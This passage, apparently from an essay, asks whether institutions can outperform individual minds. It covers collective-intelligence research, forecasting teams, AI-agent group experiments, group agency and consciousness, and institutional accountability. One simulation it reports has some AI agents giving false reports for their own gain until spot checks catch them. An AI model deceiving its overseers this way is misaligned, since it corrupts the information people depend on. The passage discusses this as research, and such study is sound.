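The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized this result in 2014, arguing that the theorem's assumptions already contain its conclusion. One assumption is that at every spot short of the best, somebody in the pool can find a better one, so a large enough random group can never get stuck. The pool also contains many copies of each angler, so the group of the best anglers consists of copies of one person and does no better than that person alone. Thompson also found a gap in the proof, and she thought the simulation showed only that randomness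 can help a search, which computer scientists already knew.

Her criticism doesn't refute the simulation's explanation, because people with the same training do get stuck in the same places. But it removes any general reason to prefer diversity to ability. Expertise also helps little in Hong and Page's lake, since knowing the value of one spot doesn't help predict the next. Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues (2019) tried smoother landscapes, in which neighbouring spots had similar values, and found that groups of the best performers could then beat random ones. Most professional work is closer to the smooth landscape, so a hospital should not pick surgeons at random, although it might benefit from hiring surgeons who trained at different schools.

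### Work that has to happen in order

Adding people can also make work faster, but only up to a point. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl observed that extra processors speed up only the part of a calculation they can share. If *s* is the fraction of the work that workers cannot share and *N* is the number of workers, the group is at most 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *N*) times as fast as one worker.

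Suppose a safety investigation would take one person 100 weeks, and ten of those weeks go to steps that must be done in order, such as choosing the method and weighing the final evidence. A thousand people could finish the other 90 weeks of work in less than a day, but the whole investigation would still take just over ten weeks. The group would be about 9.9 times as fast as one person, and adding more people could never make it more than 10 times as fast.

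Amdahl's formula overestimates how much faster a human group can work because it ignores the time spent on coordination. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a thousand people form 499,500. A hierarchy avoids most of those conversations but adds delays, and information gets lost on the way up. Frederick Brooks, who had managed a large software project at IBM, warned in 1975 that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, partly because the existing staff have to stop and train the newcomers.

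Reorganisation can raise the limit. If the investigators cut the ten weeks of sequential work to five without adding to the rest, a thousand people could finish almost 20 times as fast as one person could before the change. A slow ministry may therefore gain more by removing a step that waits for one official's signature than by doubling its staff. But a machine that thinks faster than people would also shorten the sequential steps, which hiring more people cannot do.

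### Is there such a thing as group intelligence?

In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues reported in *Science* that groups have something like an IQ. They tested 40 groups of three people and then 152 groups of two to five on tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and dividing up limited resources.

Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others. Factor analysis, a statistical method for summarising such patterns, yielded one factor that accounted for 43% of the variation in scores in the first study and 44% in the second. The next factor accounted for less than half as much. Woolley and colleagues called the main factor *c*, after *g*, the general factor behind individual IQ tests.

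Each group then faced a harder task. The first set played checkers against a computer, and the second set designed and built a model house, garage and pool under strict building rules. The correlation between *c* and the result was 0.52 for checkers and 0.28 for the building task, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The average IQ of the members was a weaker predictor, at 0.18 in both studies. Groups scored higher on *c* if their members took turns speaking more equally and were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes.

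If the way people talk to each other matters more than how clever they are, an institution could improve a great deal with the staff it has, which would strongly support the proposal. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, by members of the original team, reports a similar factor in a new set of tasks. It accounted for 49% of the variation among groups who met face to face and 41% among those who communicated only by text.

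*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 14 studies with 1,359 groups. Woolley and her collaborators reproduced the factor in every attempt, but independent researchers failed at least in part each time. Barlow and Dennis, for example, tested 86 groups and concluded that their tasks did not share a general factor, though Rowe and colleagues question how well those tasks measured ability. Bates and Gupta did find a general factor, but attributed it to the members' intelligence, which, according to *High-performing teams*, accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups.

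Rowe and colleagues also combined the results of eight samples that had related *c* to a later task. The average correlation was 0.26, with a plausible range of 0.10 to 0.40. That accounts for only about 7% of the differences in performance. All but one of the samples came from Woolley and her collaborators. In the five samples that measured members' average IQ, its correlation with performance was just 0.06. But three earlier meta-analyses of group performance had put that correlation at 0.28, so it would be rash to conclude that ability hardly matters. About 80% of the studies were also too small to detect such effects reliably.

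In the same year, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues pooled 22 studies with more than 1,300 groups. They did find a general factor, and it depended more on how members worked together than on their individual skill. Some of these researchers had also worked on the original study, so the most useful new evidence would be a large replication by independent researchers.

*c* compares groups with other groups, so even a well-established *c* would not show that groups outperform their members. A team could have the highest score in the country and still do worse than its cleverest member working alone. "Synergy", the benefit that members get from working together, matters more to the proposal, and *Collective intelligence in teams* treats research on it as separate from research on *c*.

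One obstacle to synergy is that groups talk mostly about what everybody already knows. Suppose three managers must choose between two candidates. All three know about Anna's two strengths, but each knows about a different one of Ben's three. Each manager therefore prefers Anna by two strengths to one, although together they know enough to prefer Ben by three to two. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) cites an analysis of 65 studies in which groups discussed far more shared than unshared information. Groups whose information was split among members were also much less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the complete information.

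### A chess crowd, a mathematics blog and a forecasting tournament

Laboratory groups usually consist of a few people who work together for an hour or two. Larger and longer collaborations give a better idea of what good organisation can achieve.

In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played an online game against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries who had a day to vote on each move. Four teenage experts recommended moves, and one of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, came to coordinate much of the analysis on a public forum. The World introduced a new idea on its tenth move, and the game lasted four months before Kasparov won on move 62. He said he had never put so much effort into a game.

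The crowd played far better than its average member could have, and probably better than Krush would have alone. But most voters relied on a few strong players and on the chess programs those players used to check their ideas, so the good moves didn't come from voting alone. The arrangement was also fragile. Late in the game, a delay kept Krush's recommendation off the website while people were voting, and the World chose a weaker move. Kasparov could also read the World's plans on the forum, a disadvantage for any institution that deliberates in public against a secretive opponent.

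Mathematics suits open collaboration better, because anyone with enough training can check a proof. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to help find a more elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which mathematicians had proved in 1991 by advanced methods. The theorem is about a kind of noughts and crosses on boards with many dimensions. Roughly, if someone fills any fixed percentage of the squares, however small, the filled squares must include a complete line once the board has enough dimensions.

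In the first Polymath project, 27 people wrote about 800 substantial comments within 37 days, and Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded. An idea that one person could not finish was often what another needed. The contributors included Gowers and Terence Tao, both Fields Medallists, so the project is evidence of what a well-organised group of experts can do, but little evidence about crowds of amateurs.

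A later Polymath project shows more clearly what the group added. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known mathematician working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie less than 70 million apart. The Polymath group divided his argument into parts, improved each of them and lowered the figure to 4,680. James Maynard then independently found a different method that reduced it to 600, and the group, now with Maynard's help, used this method to reach 246. Both ideas came from individuals. The group was extremely good at developing them, but several other Polymath projects stalled without such an idea.

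The best evidence on teams comes from forecasting. Between 2011 and 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a leader's fall or a border clash. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won it easily. The organisers scored forecasts by squared error, so lower scores were better. In the simplest version, someone who gives 70% to an event that happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09.

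In the first year, the project assigned forecasters at random to work alone or in teams. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in their book *Superforecasting* (2015) that teams were on average 23% more accurate. Because assignment was random, this is good evidence that sharing information and criticising each other's reasoning made people better forecasters. The project then put its top 2% of forecasters, the "superforecasters", in teams of their own. The project's prediction markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%, and the superforecasters beat the markets by 15% to 30%. Choosing the right people therefore made at least as much difference as teamwork.

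The project also found a better way to combine forecasts than taking the average. Suppose two people start from even odds, and each has a separate piece of evidence that raises the probability to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Anyone who had both pieces could multiply the odds to get 49 to 9, or about 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is only 70%. The project's formula therefore pushed the combined forecast further towards 0% or 100%. In such cases the group does know more than any of its members, but the adjustment would make the forecast overconfident if everyone's evidence came from the same article.

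### Why cities gain from size and firms don't

Forecasting teams have about a dozen members, while governments and large firms have many thousands. The physicists Geoffrey West and Luis Bettencourt bought data on more than 23,000 listed companies to study how size affects performance. They reported in 2010 that profit per employee falls as companies grow. West blamed bureaucracy, which in his view almost always outweighs the savings that come with size.

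A later paper that West co-wrote, *Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies* (Zhang, Kempes and colleagues, 2021), measured a company's size by its assets, the total value of what it owns. It used records of 31,553 companies on American markets from 1950 to 2018 and 3,160 on Chinese markets from 1996 to 2020. Net income grew roughly in proportion to assets raised to the power of 0.85 in the American data and 0.83 in the Chinese data. With an exponent of 0.85, a company with twice the assets makes only about 1.8 times the profit, so each dollar of assets earns about 10% less.

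Cities, by contrast, produce more per person as they grow. In West and Bettencourt's research, total wages and patents rise faster than population, with exponents often near 1.15. At that rate, a city of two million produces about 11% more per person than a city of one million. Crime also rises faster than population, so larger cities increase harmful contact between people as well as useful contact.

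One explanation is that many decisions in a large company go through a few managers, while people in a city can meet, trade and copy each other without anyone's approval. This would strengthen the case for institutions that leave people free to find their own partners. But ambitious people also move to big cities, which would raise output per head even if city size itself had no effect.

The figures for companies are an even less direct measure of intelligence. A big company may accept a lower return because it has already taken its best opportunities, not because its staff think less well together. Zhang and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but they suggest that large firms have to spend more of their assets defending their market share, or that they are limited by the size of the market.

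They also point out that the market as a whole grows exponentially although the average company does not, probably because new companies keep replacing old ones. Governments are harder to improve this way. A badly run company can go bankrupt and lose its customers to a better one, but people still need a health ministry when theirs is badly run, so reformers have to repair it while it keeps running.

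### Testing organisation with AI agents

In studies of people, it is hard to separate the effect of the members' ability from the effect of how they work together, because experimenters can't make a committee's members more intelligent and run the same meeting again. With AI agents, they can change either the model or the group's rules and keep the other fixed. Two experiments from 2026 used this approach.

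In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied MoltBook, a social network where more than two million AI agents post and comment. The researchers added their own agents, disguised as ordinary users, to post 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems from many fields. Two of the models that commonly power MoltBook's agents also answered the questions alone. GPT-5.2 got 7.0% right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 15.7%. On MoltBook, only four questions (0.19%) received at least one comment with the right answer.

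The main reason is that 98.4% of the posts received no comment. On the 35 questions that did, MoltBook got four right, GPT-5.2 five and Claude Sonnet 4.6 seven, but these numbers are too small to show which was better. Most of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, often just praise for the question.

The cause is clearer in an easier test, in which the researchers posted 103 school-level arithmetic problems and scattered the necessary facts among comments by different agents. Ninety-three of the posts got no outside reply. The other ten drew 12 attempted answers, and 11 were correct. In another test, agents only had to reply with the next number in a count, but 35 of the 50 posts got no reply, and only six of the 17 comments continued the count correctly.

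The agents could clearly combine information when they tried, so their ability was not the main problem. But nobody had given them a reason to answer. The experiment compares a crowd that mostly ignored a question with models that the researchers had asked to answer it, and a crowd of people with no reason to respond might do no better. The experiment is strong evidence that having many capable members is not enough to make a group capable. It doesn't show what the same agents could do with roles, deadlines and a shared task.

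Han tested what rules can add to a group. In one puzzle, there are 12 possible answers and 16 cards, each of which eliminates some answers. Several copies of a small model each see a few cards and report what they learn. The "institution" is a set of rules that checks each report against the original card and puts the valid ones in a shared table. A final copy of the model uses the table to choose the answer.

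With three copies that saw two cards each, the group was right 26% of the time. With four copies that together saw every card exactly once, it was right every time. It also scored 58 percentage points higher than a much larger model that worked without the rules but had the same cards and number of model calls. The small model had 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the large one had 70 billion.

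Another of Han's puzzles recreates the copied newspaper, with several reports repeating the same wrong clue, so a vote or a free discussion tends to confirm it. With a rule that checked each report against its source, the small model scored 68 points higher than the large one. In a separate simulation, some agents reported falsely for their own gain. Checking a tenth of the reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%, but penalties had no effect when inspectors could not tell whether a report was false.

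Stronger models needed the rules less. In three other tests, Han gave three leading models all the raw information. The tests covered keeping a record up to date, finding the right expert and dealing with unreliable reports. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from the rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained something and DeepSeek V3.2 gained a lot. Apparently, a sufficiently capable model can do for itself what the rules do for a weaker one, as long as it receives all the information.

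These puzzles are artificial and have clear answers, and the institution could check against a perfect copy of the evidence, which a real ministry doesn't have. Still, the result gives supporters of institutions a more precise claim than "organisation beats talent". Organisation helps most when information is scattered, wrong or copied from one source, and it can't replace an insight that no member is able to have.

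### Which tasks suit a group

In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner proposed sorting group tasks by how the members' contributions combine. In some tasks the contributions add up, in others one correct answer is enough, and in others everybody has to succeed. The evidence suggests there are slightly more types than these three.

| Kind of task | Example | What a group gains |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pieces of work | Recording infections in every town | A great deal, until coordination or the sequential steps take over |
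| Judgements based on different evidence | Forecasting where an epidemic will spread | A great deal over the average member, and often something over the best |
| A search with an answer that is easy to check | Finding a drug that works in trials | A good deal, if members search in different ways |
| One connected line of thought | Inventing a new scientific theory | Little beyond the best member, apart from criticism and help with the details |
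| A chain in which every link has to hold | Keeping a vaccine cold from factory to clinic | Nothing, and often a loss |

The same institution may have to do all of these tasks at once. In an epidemic, a health ministry that treats them alike will organise some of them badly. It should have thousands of doctors report cases, and have forecasters make their first estimates independently. But it would gain little by asking a committee of forty to invent the theory behind a vaccine.

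Critics of bureaucracy have in mind tasks like getting the vaccine to the clinic, where each extra person adds another chance of failure. If five people handle the vaccine in turn and each keeps it cold 98% of the time, about 10% of deliveries will spoil, compared with 2% if one equally careful person did everything. Better organisation can prevent most of this spoilage. If a colleague at each stage catches nine out of ten mistakes in time to correct them, only about 1% of deliveries will spoil, which is better than any of the five could manage alone.

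## Whether an institution can be an agent or a conscious being

A group can outperform its members without wanting anything, as a prediction market does. But people say that a company wants to expand into Brazil, or that a ministry believes a drug is safe, and some philosophers think such statements can be literally true. If they are right, some of the institutions the proposal would strengthen are agents, and their goals matter.

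In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, the philosopher Christian List (2015) uses the usual definition of an agent as a system that acts on its picture of the world to reach its goals. The definition doesn't require a brain or feelings, so a group with the right organisation can meet it. For example, a company that owns a supermarket may be an agent, while the group of people who happen to be shopping there is not. A thermostat arguably qualifies too, because it registers the temperature and works towards a target. But List sees little point in calling it an agent, since a simple mechanical explanation works just as well.

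### The discursive dilemma

List developed his account of group agents with Philip Pettit, and much of it rests on a puzzle about voting. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) credits the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager with finding the puzzle in courts. Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder owes a customer compensation. By law, the builder has to pay only if there was a valid contract (P) and the builder's conduct would break such a contract (Q).

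| | P: valid contract? | Q: conduct that breaks it? | P and Q: must the builder pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority contradicts itself by holding that there was a contract and that the builder broke it, and yet that the builder owes nothing.

The court could vote only on the conclusion. The builder then owes nothing, but the court can't give a consistent majority opinion to explain why. Or it could vote on P and Q separately and deduce the conclusion from the results. The builder then has to pay, although two of the three judges think the builder shouldn't. The court could also keep the majority's conclusion and overrule the majority on one of the premises, for instance by declaring that the builder kept to the contract.

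Voting on premises can even produce a decision that nobody supports. Pettit imagines a company whose workers own it and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy equipment that protects against electric shocks. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the equipment works and everyone can afford the loss. One worker doubts that the equipment works, another doubts that the danger is serious, and a third can't afford the loss, so all three oppose the purchase. But each condition has a majority of two to one, so a vote on the conditions commits the company to buying the equipment.

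Pettit and List proved in 2002 that no voting rule can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it lets members hold any consistent set of views, gives every member equal influence and treats every proposition the same way. Voting on premises avoids inconsistency by breaking the last condition, since it counts votes on the premises but ignores votes on the conclusion.

Groups that never discuss their reasons can have the same problem over time. In another of Pettit's examples, a political party votes in March against raising taxes and in June for spending more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more on everything else. A third of the members might want to pay for defence by cutting other services, another third might want to pay for other services by cutting defence, and the rest might want higher taxes and more of both. Each member's plan is consistent,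 but majorities oppose higher taxes and support more spending on both defence and everything else, which is impossible without borrowing.

A government that consulted the public through Polis could get the same three majorities, because participants vote on each statement separately. The public would really agree on each point, but the government would still not have a budget.

### From consistency to a mind of its own

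Pettit argues that a group with a lasting purpose can't tolerate such contradictions for long. A party that promised all three things would be ridiculed, and if it tried to carry them out, its policies would undermine each other. It could occasionally drop an earlier promise, but if it always did, nobody would take its promises seriously. It will therefore often have to let earlier decisions settle later ones, whatever most members think by then.

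According to Pettit, this makes the group an agent in its own right. It keeps its judgements consistent and acts on them, as people expect of an agent. Its judgements can also differ from its members'. The workers' company, for example, judges that the safety equipment is worth buying, although every worker personally thinks it is not.

Pettit doesn't claim that the company has experiences or that a spirit hovers over it. He accepts that it would be an unusual agent, because it has no eyes or memory apart from those of its members and forms opinions only about matters related to its purpose.

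Critics object that only individuals think and act. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that when people say the working class is determined to resist a law, they just mean that most workers are. His account can't be right for the workers' company, because the company's judgement is the opposite of what all its members think.

A more careful critic can accept the example and point out that the company's decision still follows from three people's votes and a rule for combining them. Someone who knew both could predict the decision without mentioning a group mind. Defenders reply that two groups with the same set of opinions among their members can reach opposite decisions if they use different rules, so the members' opinions alone do not always determine what a group thinks.

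List adds that economists explain markets well by treating firms as agents, and that people should provisionally believe in whatever their best theories refer to. But successful theories also contain convenient fictions. A statistician can use an average family with 1.7 children without believing that any such family exists.

The example of the workers' company supports the claim that consistent reasoning, like bad incentives, can lead an organisation to do what none of its members would choose. This claim is more modest than saying that the company has a group mind, but it is true however philosophers describe it, and it is what matters to anyone designing an institution.

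Voting on premises also gives members a reason to lie. Judge 2 believes there was a valid contract but thinks the builder kept to it. If the judges vote honestly on the premises, the builder will have to pay. Judge 2 can prevent this by voting that there was no valid contract. The court then finds by two votes to one that there was none, and the builder does not have to pay. The court's official view is still consistent, but only one judge believes its finding about the contract. An institution that reasons this way needs members who report their beliefs honestly, because otherwise its judgements may be wrong even when they are consistent.

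### Testing for agency from the outside

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) looks only at how a group behaves, whereas Pettit looks at how it reasons. The paper compares a detailed model of the individuals with a much simpler model that treats the group as one actor pursuing a goal. Both models predict what happens when someone intervenes, for example by changing a price or a rule. If their predictions match, the group counts as a collective agent.

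Any behaviour is compatible with liking all outcomes equally, so if such a vague goal were enough, even a rock would count as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore distinguish trivial agents from those whose behaviour changes when their circumstances do. They prove that, under certain conditions, a group can't be a non-trivial agent if its members stick to fixed policies whatever happens around them.

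The main example is a common type of learning program with two parts. The "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the "actor" chooses the action with the highest prediction. The critic aims only at accuracy and the actor only at high predictions, so neither aims at the reward. Together, however, they behave exactly like a single agent that aims at reward. A company could work the same way if it paid its analysts for accurate profit forecasts and promoted managers who followed those forecasts. It would pursue profit even if none of these people cared about it.

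To apply the test to a firm, imagine a company that sells bottled lemonade. An economist treats it as one actor that wants profit and predicts that it will switch to cans if the government taxes plastic bottles and switch back if the tax ends. The economist might also predict that it will use less sugar when sugar becomes expensive, as long as customers don't notice. If such predictions keep coming true, the company passes the test, and the economist doesn't need to know what its staff think about plastic. A company whose departments were always sabotaging each other might fail the test.

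When a fire alarm rings in a theatre, everyone in the audience wants to get out. A single agent trying to empty the building quickly would send people to all the exits, but a real crowd may rush to the door it came in by and leave the side doors almost unused. If someone locks the main door, the crowd may jam at the next one, even though each person reacts sensibly. The single-agent model predicts this badly, so the crowd fails the test for that goal. Trained ushers could make the same audience behave much more like one agent by directing people to every exit.

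The audience shows that a shared goal isn't enough, and Jørgensen and colleagues give a small mathematical example. Suppose two hospital departments can each use an old or a new system for patient records. The hospital gains 2 if both use the new one, 1 if both use the old one and 0 if their systems don't match. Both departments want what is best for the hospital. But if both now use the old system, either would make things worse by switching alone, so they may keep using it. A single agent in charge of both would switch both at once. The departments would behave like that agent if each could count on the other to follow.

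The researchers also measured how voting rules affect collective agency in a simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens. Citizens differed in how much they gained from pollution and how much they suffered from the world's total pollution. Each country chose its pollution level by vote. The researchers then changed how much citizens gained from pollution, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as one agent.

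One voting rule chose the level with the greatest total benefit to citizens and used payments to give citizens a reason to be honest. Under this rule, the predictions had 95% less error than assuming no change. When countries chose the median citizen's preferred level, they had 89% less error. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the predictions were 9% worse than assuming no change.

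These figures illustrate the method but provide little evidence about actual countries. The researchers knew in advance that the first rule would fit their model exactly, and the last result may partly reflect how hard it is to predict a lottery. Still, the simulation shows that a group's degree of agency can depend on its voting rule as well as on its members. Institutional designers could use this to increase or reduce an institution's agency.

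The results also count against the view that every human group is an agent. *The other superintelligence*, a blog post, suggests that no reasonable definition of "intelligent agent" would exclude a human collective. List's definition excludes the supermarket shoppers, and the behavioural test excludes the theatre crowd. The post's example is American culture, which makes people feel guilty when they are unproductive. This shows that a culture can influence people, but things without goals, such as a cold winter, can influence people too.

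### Awareness without experience

An agent need not feel anything. List distinguishes awareness, which means having information and being able to use it, from experience. He thinks group agents can certainly be aware. It makes sense to ask what the FBI knew during an investigation, and the answer isn't simply everything its individual employees knew. List's university even has a kind of sleep during the holidays, when its offices close and its email accounts send automatic replies, but a scandal in the newspapers would wake it.

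Whether a group could have experiences is much less clear. In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block used a thought experiment to argue against functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system's parts do and not on what they are made of. He imagined each person in China doing the job of one brain cell for an hour. They signal each other by two-way radio and together control an artificial body as a brain would. If functionalism is true, the whole system should have whatever experiences a brain with that organisation has. If the body stubs its toe, the nation should feel a pain that no person in it feels. Block found this very hard to believe and concluded that functionalism leaves something out.

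The example depends heavily on intuition. The philosopher Bryce Huebner, whom List quotes, replies that it is just as hard to imagine how a mass of neurons, blood and bones could be conscious, and yet people are. Survey evidence is mixed. List cites one study in which people readily said groups have intentions but were much less willing to say they have feelings, and another suggesting that this reluctance varies between cultures.

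Block's nation is also very unlike a real country, whose citizens trade, argue and fill in tax returns rather than copy the workings of a brain. So even if Block's China would feel pain, a real country might not.

In 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Materialism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. Most materialists think rabbits are conscious, and they would probably say the same of intelligent aliens with very different bodies. Schwitzgebel imagines aliens whose brains are spread across detachable limbs, and others whose heads contain colonies of insects instead of neurons. If these creatures behaved intelligently and talked about their feelings, denying that they had any would seem prejudiced.

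But once materialists accept that such aliens are conscious, they can't easily exclude the United States. They can't object that its parts are far apart, since the limbs are too, or that its parts are living creatures, since the insects are too. The country, by which Schwitzgebel means its people as well as its government, takes in vast amounts of information, monitors itself and responds to threats in complicated ways. He thinks it does these things at least as well as a small mammal.

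The argument is conditional, so a reader who finds the conclusion absurd could take it as a reason to doubt materialism. Materialists can also look for a principled difference between a country and a rabbit. To find one, they need a theory of what makes a physical system conscious, and List goes through several.

| What consciousness requires | Can an institution have it? | A problem with the theory |
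|---|---|---|
| Any kind of agency | Yes | It may make thermostats conscious |
| Thoughts about one's own thoughts | Yes, with the right organisation | It seems to exclude many animals |
| A living brain | No | It rules out aliens without saying why |
| A central exchange that shares information among specialised parts | Yes, in principle | It doesn't explain why the information would feel like anything |
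| Highly integrated information | Probably very little | It is hard to measure, and critics think it isn't enough |

### How integrated a company is

List relies on the last of these, integrated information theory. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed the theory in 2004. It equates consciousness with a kind of information that scientists can in principle measure, and the measure is called phi (Φ).

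List uses a simplified version of Φ by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. To calculate it, one divides a system into two parts, takes one part in its present state, sets the other at random, and measures how uncertain the first part's next state becomes. One then does the same in the other direction and adds the two amounts. After every possible division has been tried, Φ is the total for the division where the parts depend on each other least, allowing for their sizes.

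Suppose each switch in a ring of 100 copies its left-hand neighbour at each step. If the ring is divided into two arcs of 50, only one switch in each arc copies a switch in the other, so each arc depends on the other for one bit, a single yes-or-no answer. Φ, which measures integration, is therefore two bits. It would be the same for a ring of only two switches, so a system can grow much larger without becoming more integrated. If each switch turned on and off independently of the others, Φ would be zero.

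Some evidence supports the theory. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has more neurons than the cortex but doesn't seem to produce consciousness, and its parts appear to be much less integrated. When researchers send a magnetic pulse into a conscious person's brain, it sets off a varied pattern of activity across much of the cortex. In unconscious people, the response either stays in one place or is the same everywhere.

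List gives three reasons to think that Φ is low in companies, courts and states. Most large organisations consist of departments that depend more on their own staff than on each other, so dividing them would lose little. A board of directors would keep much of its order if some of its members behaved randomly. Finally, most of the thinking in an organisation happens inside individual heads, and the connections between people add relatively little. He concludes that a typical group agent has a lower Φ than a mouse's brain and so has almost no experience, if any.

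The argument about the board is weaker than the other two. If half the directors start making random proposals, the others may respond calmly and follow the rules of procedure, but they will respond differently to each proposal. That variation counts as dependence under Φ, so an orderly board can still be highly integrated. The argument about departments is more convincing, because a factory and a sales office in different cities can run for days with little contact.

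Tononi and Christof Koch's theory includes an exclusion postulate, which says that when one system contains another, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious. A person's brain almost certainly has a higher Φ than the company the person works for, so the company can't be conscious. But the postulate also implies that if a company's Φ ever exceeded that of its employees' brains, the employees would stop being conscious. Schwitzgebel rejects the postulate, and List doesn't rely on it.

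Aaronson objects to the theory as a whole. He describes a system that would have an enormous Φ while doing only dull, mechanical calculation, and it would be odd to call such a system conscious. This shows at most that a high Φ isn't enough for consciousness. List needs only the claim that consciousness requires a high Φ, which the example doesn't challenge.

A more serious weakness is that nobody has calculated Φ for a company. That would require a complete map of how the company's parts affect each other, so List's conclusion is an informed guess based on a disputed theory. *What it might be like to be a group agent* calls his rejection of group consciousness "too quick" and argues that groups could in principle be integrated enough. List also allows that a science-fiction group might be integrated enough. They therefore disagree more about what people might one day build than about today's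 companies.

### Institutions that predict

Some writers who describe institutions as sentient mean something weaker than consciousness. Clippinger (2024), in *Moving Beyond the Left-Right Divide*, uses "sentient agents" for people, machines and whole societies, which in his account all survive by predicting their surroundings. He draws on the free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience and physics. Free energy roughly measures how badly a system's expectations fit what it senses. A living thing has to keep it low, either by changing its expectations or by changing the world to match them.

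A health ministry that expects 200 cases of flu and sees 900 can revise its forecast, and it can also vaccinate people to reduce the number of cases. This describes a perceptive government well, but it doesn't require the ministry to feel alarmed.

A government can also predict accurately and still govern badly. The ministry could avoid unpleasant surprises by no longer counting cases, and a government could make its citizens more predictable by banning protests. Clippinger describes authoritarian rule as the simplest way to get order when a republic can't agree. He hopes competing groups will instead combine their beliefs and find arrangements that benefit them all. But forecasts alone wouldn't settle whether the party in Pettit's example should cut defence or hospitals.

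One of Clippinger's central claims is that researchers can study ideologies as rigorously as they study genes, though he says this is still a conjecture. He also sees no essential difference between natural and artificial intelligence and wants adaptive machines to help run democracies. His work therefore gives little support to anyone who wants institutions to replace artificial minds.

### Why the proposal should not want feeling

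The proposal needs institutions that are capable, but they don't have to be sentient, and it would be a problem if they were. People would have made a mind with interests of its own, which is what the proposal set out to avoid. Abolishing an agency might be a kind of killing, and cutting its budget might hurt it. A government that wanted to merge two ministries would have to consider their welfare as well as the public's. That welfare would be very hard to assess, because any statement a ministry made about its feelings would be written by a person, such as a press officer.

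If List is right, people can reform or close institutions without worrying about this. He holds that only a conscious being can have rights for its own sake, so a company should have a right only if granting it serves individuals. He applies this to *Citizens United*, the 2010 case in which the US Supreme Court extended free-speech rights in election campaigns to corporations. On his view, whether the ruling is justified depends on how it affects people, not on the corporations' own interest in speaking.

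Supporters of institutional intelligence want to connect people more closely and share information more widely. On some of the theories in List's table, those changes would move an institution towards consciousness, which is a small reason for caution. His estimates suggest that existing institutions are so far from being conscious that ordinary reforms carry almost no risk. A plan to link thousands of brains or AI systems into one tightly connected decision-maker would be more worrying.

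Agency is harder for an institution to avoid than feeling, because some institutions need it. People rely on a pension fund to keep a promise for forty years, even when most of its current managers would rather spend the money on something else. Courts need consistent judgements so that people know what the law requires. But an organisation that can keep a good promise against its members' wishes can also stick to a bad policy against their wishes, and List and Pettit think it should bear responsibility as a body when it does.

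Other useful work requires much less agency. A government can learn what many people know or want from a disease register, a prediction market or a Polis survey, none of which needs to pursue a policy of its own. A country that feared powerful agents of any kind could invest most heavily in institutions like these and leave decisions to bodies that voters can replace.

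## Whether people can control a powerful institution

Voters may be able to replace the head of an institution without controlling it. Control requires accountability, which means that someone has to explain a decision and can be judged and punished for it. Control also requires that the institution's goals align with those of the people it should serve. Institutions can lack both even when most of the people in them are decent.

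### Harm without a culprit

On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water poured onto the car deck, the ship capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. The officer who should have checked them thought he saw the man coming and left for his post on the bridge. The captain couldn't see the doors from there, and assumed they were closed because nobody had told him otherwise. Captains had asked the company for a warning light for the doors, but managers had refused.

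When many people contribute to a result, each may do too little, or know too little, to deserve much of the blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about governments. A policy passes through advisers, ministers and local offices, and most of the people involved can truthfully say that it would have gone ahead without them.

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies, a former bank analyst, describes a different way for responsibility to disappear. In an "accountability sink", staff apply a rule that none of them can change, so a complaint never reaches anyone who could act on it. One of his examples is a shipment of 440 squirrels that arrived at Amsterdam's airport in 1999 without the right papers. The rules required such animals to be destroyed, and airline staff put them through a shredder. The staff could not make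 an exception, and the officials responsible for the rule did not have to see the animals.

Several people could each have prevented the ferry disaster, whereas the people on the spot at the airport had no authority to prevent anything. Fixed rules can be useful. For example, a student can't bribe an examiner to change a mark if the examiner has no power to change it. But somebody needs the power to make exceptions, and complaints have to reach the people who write the rules.

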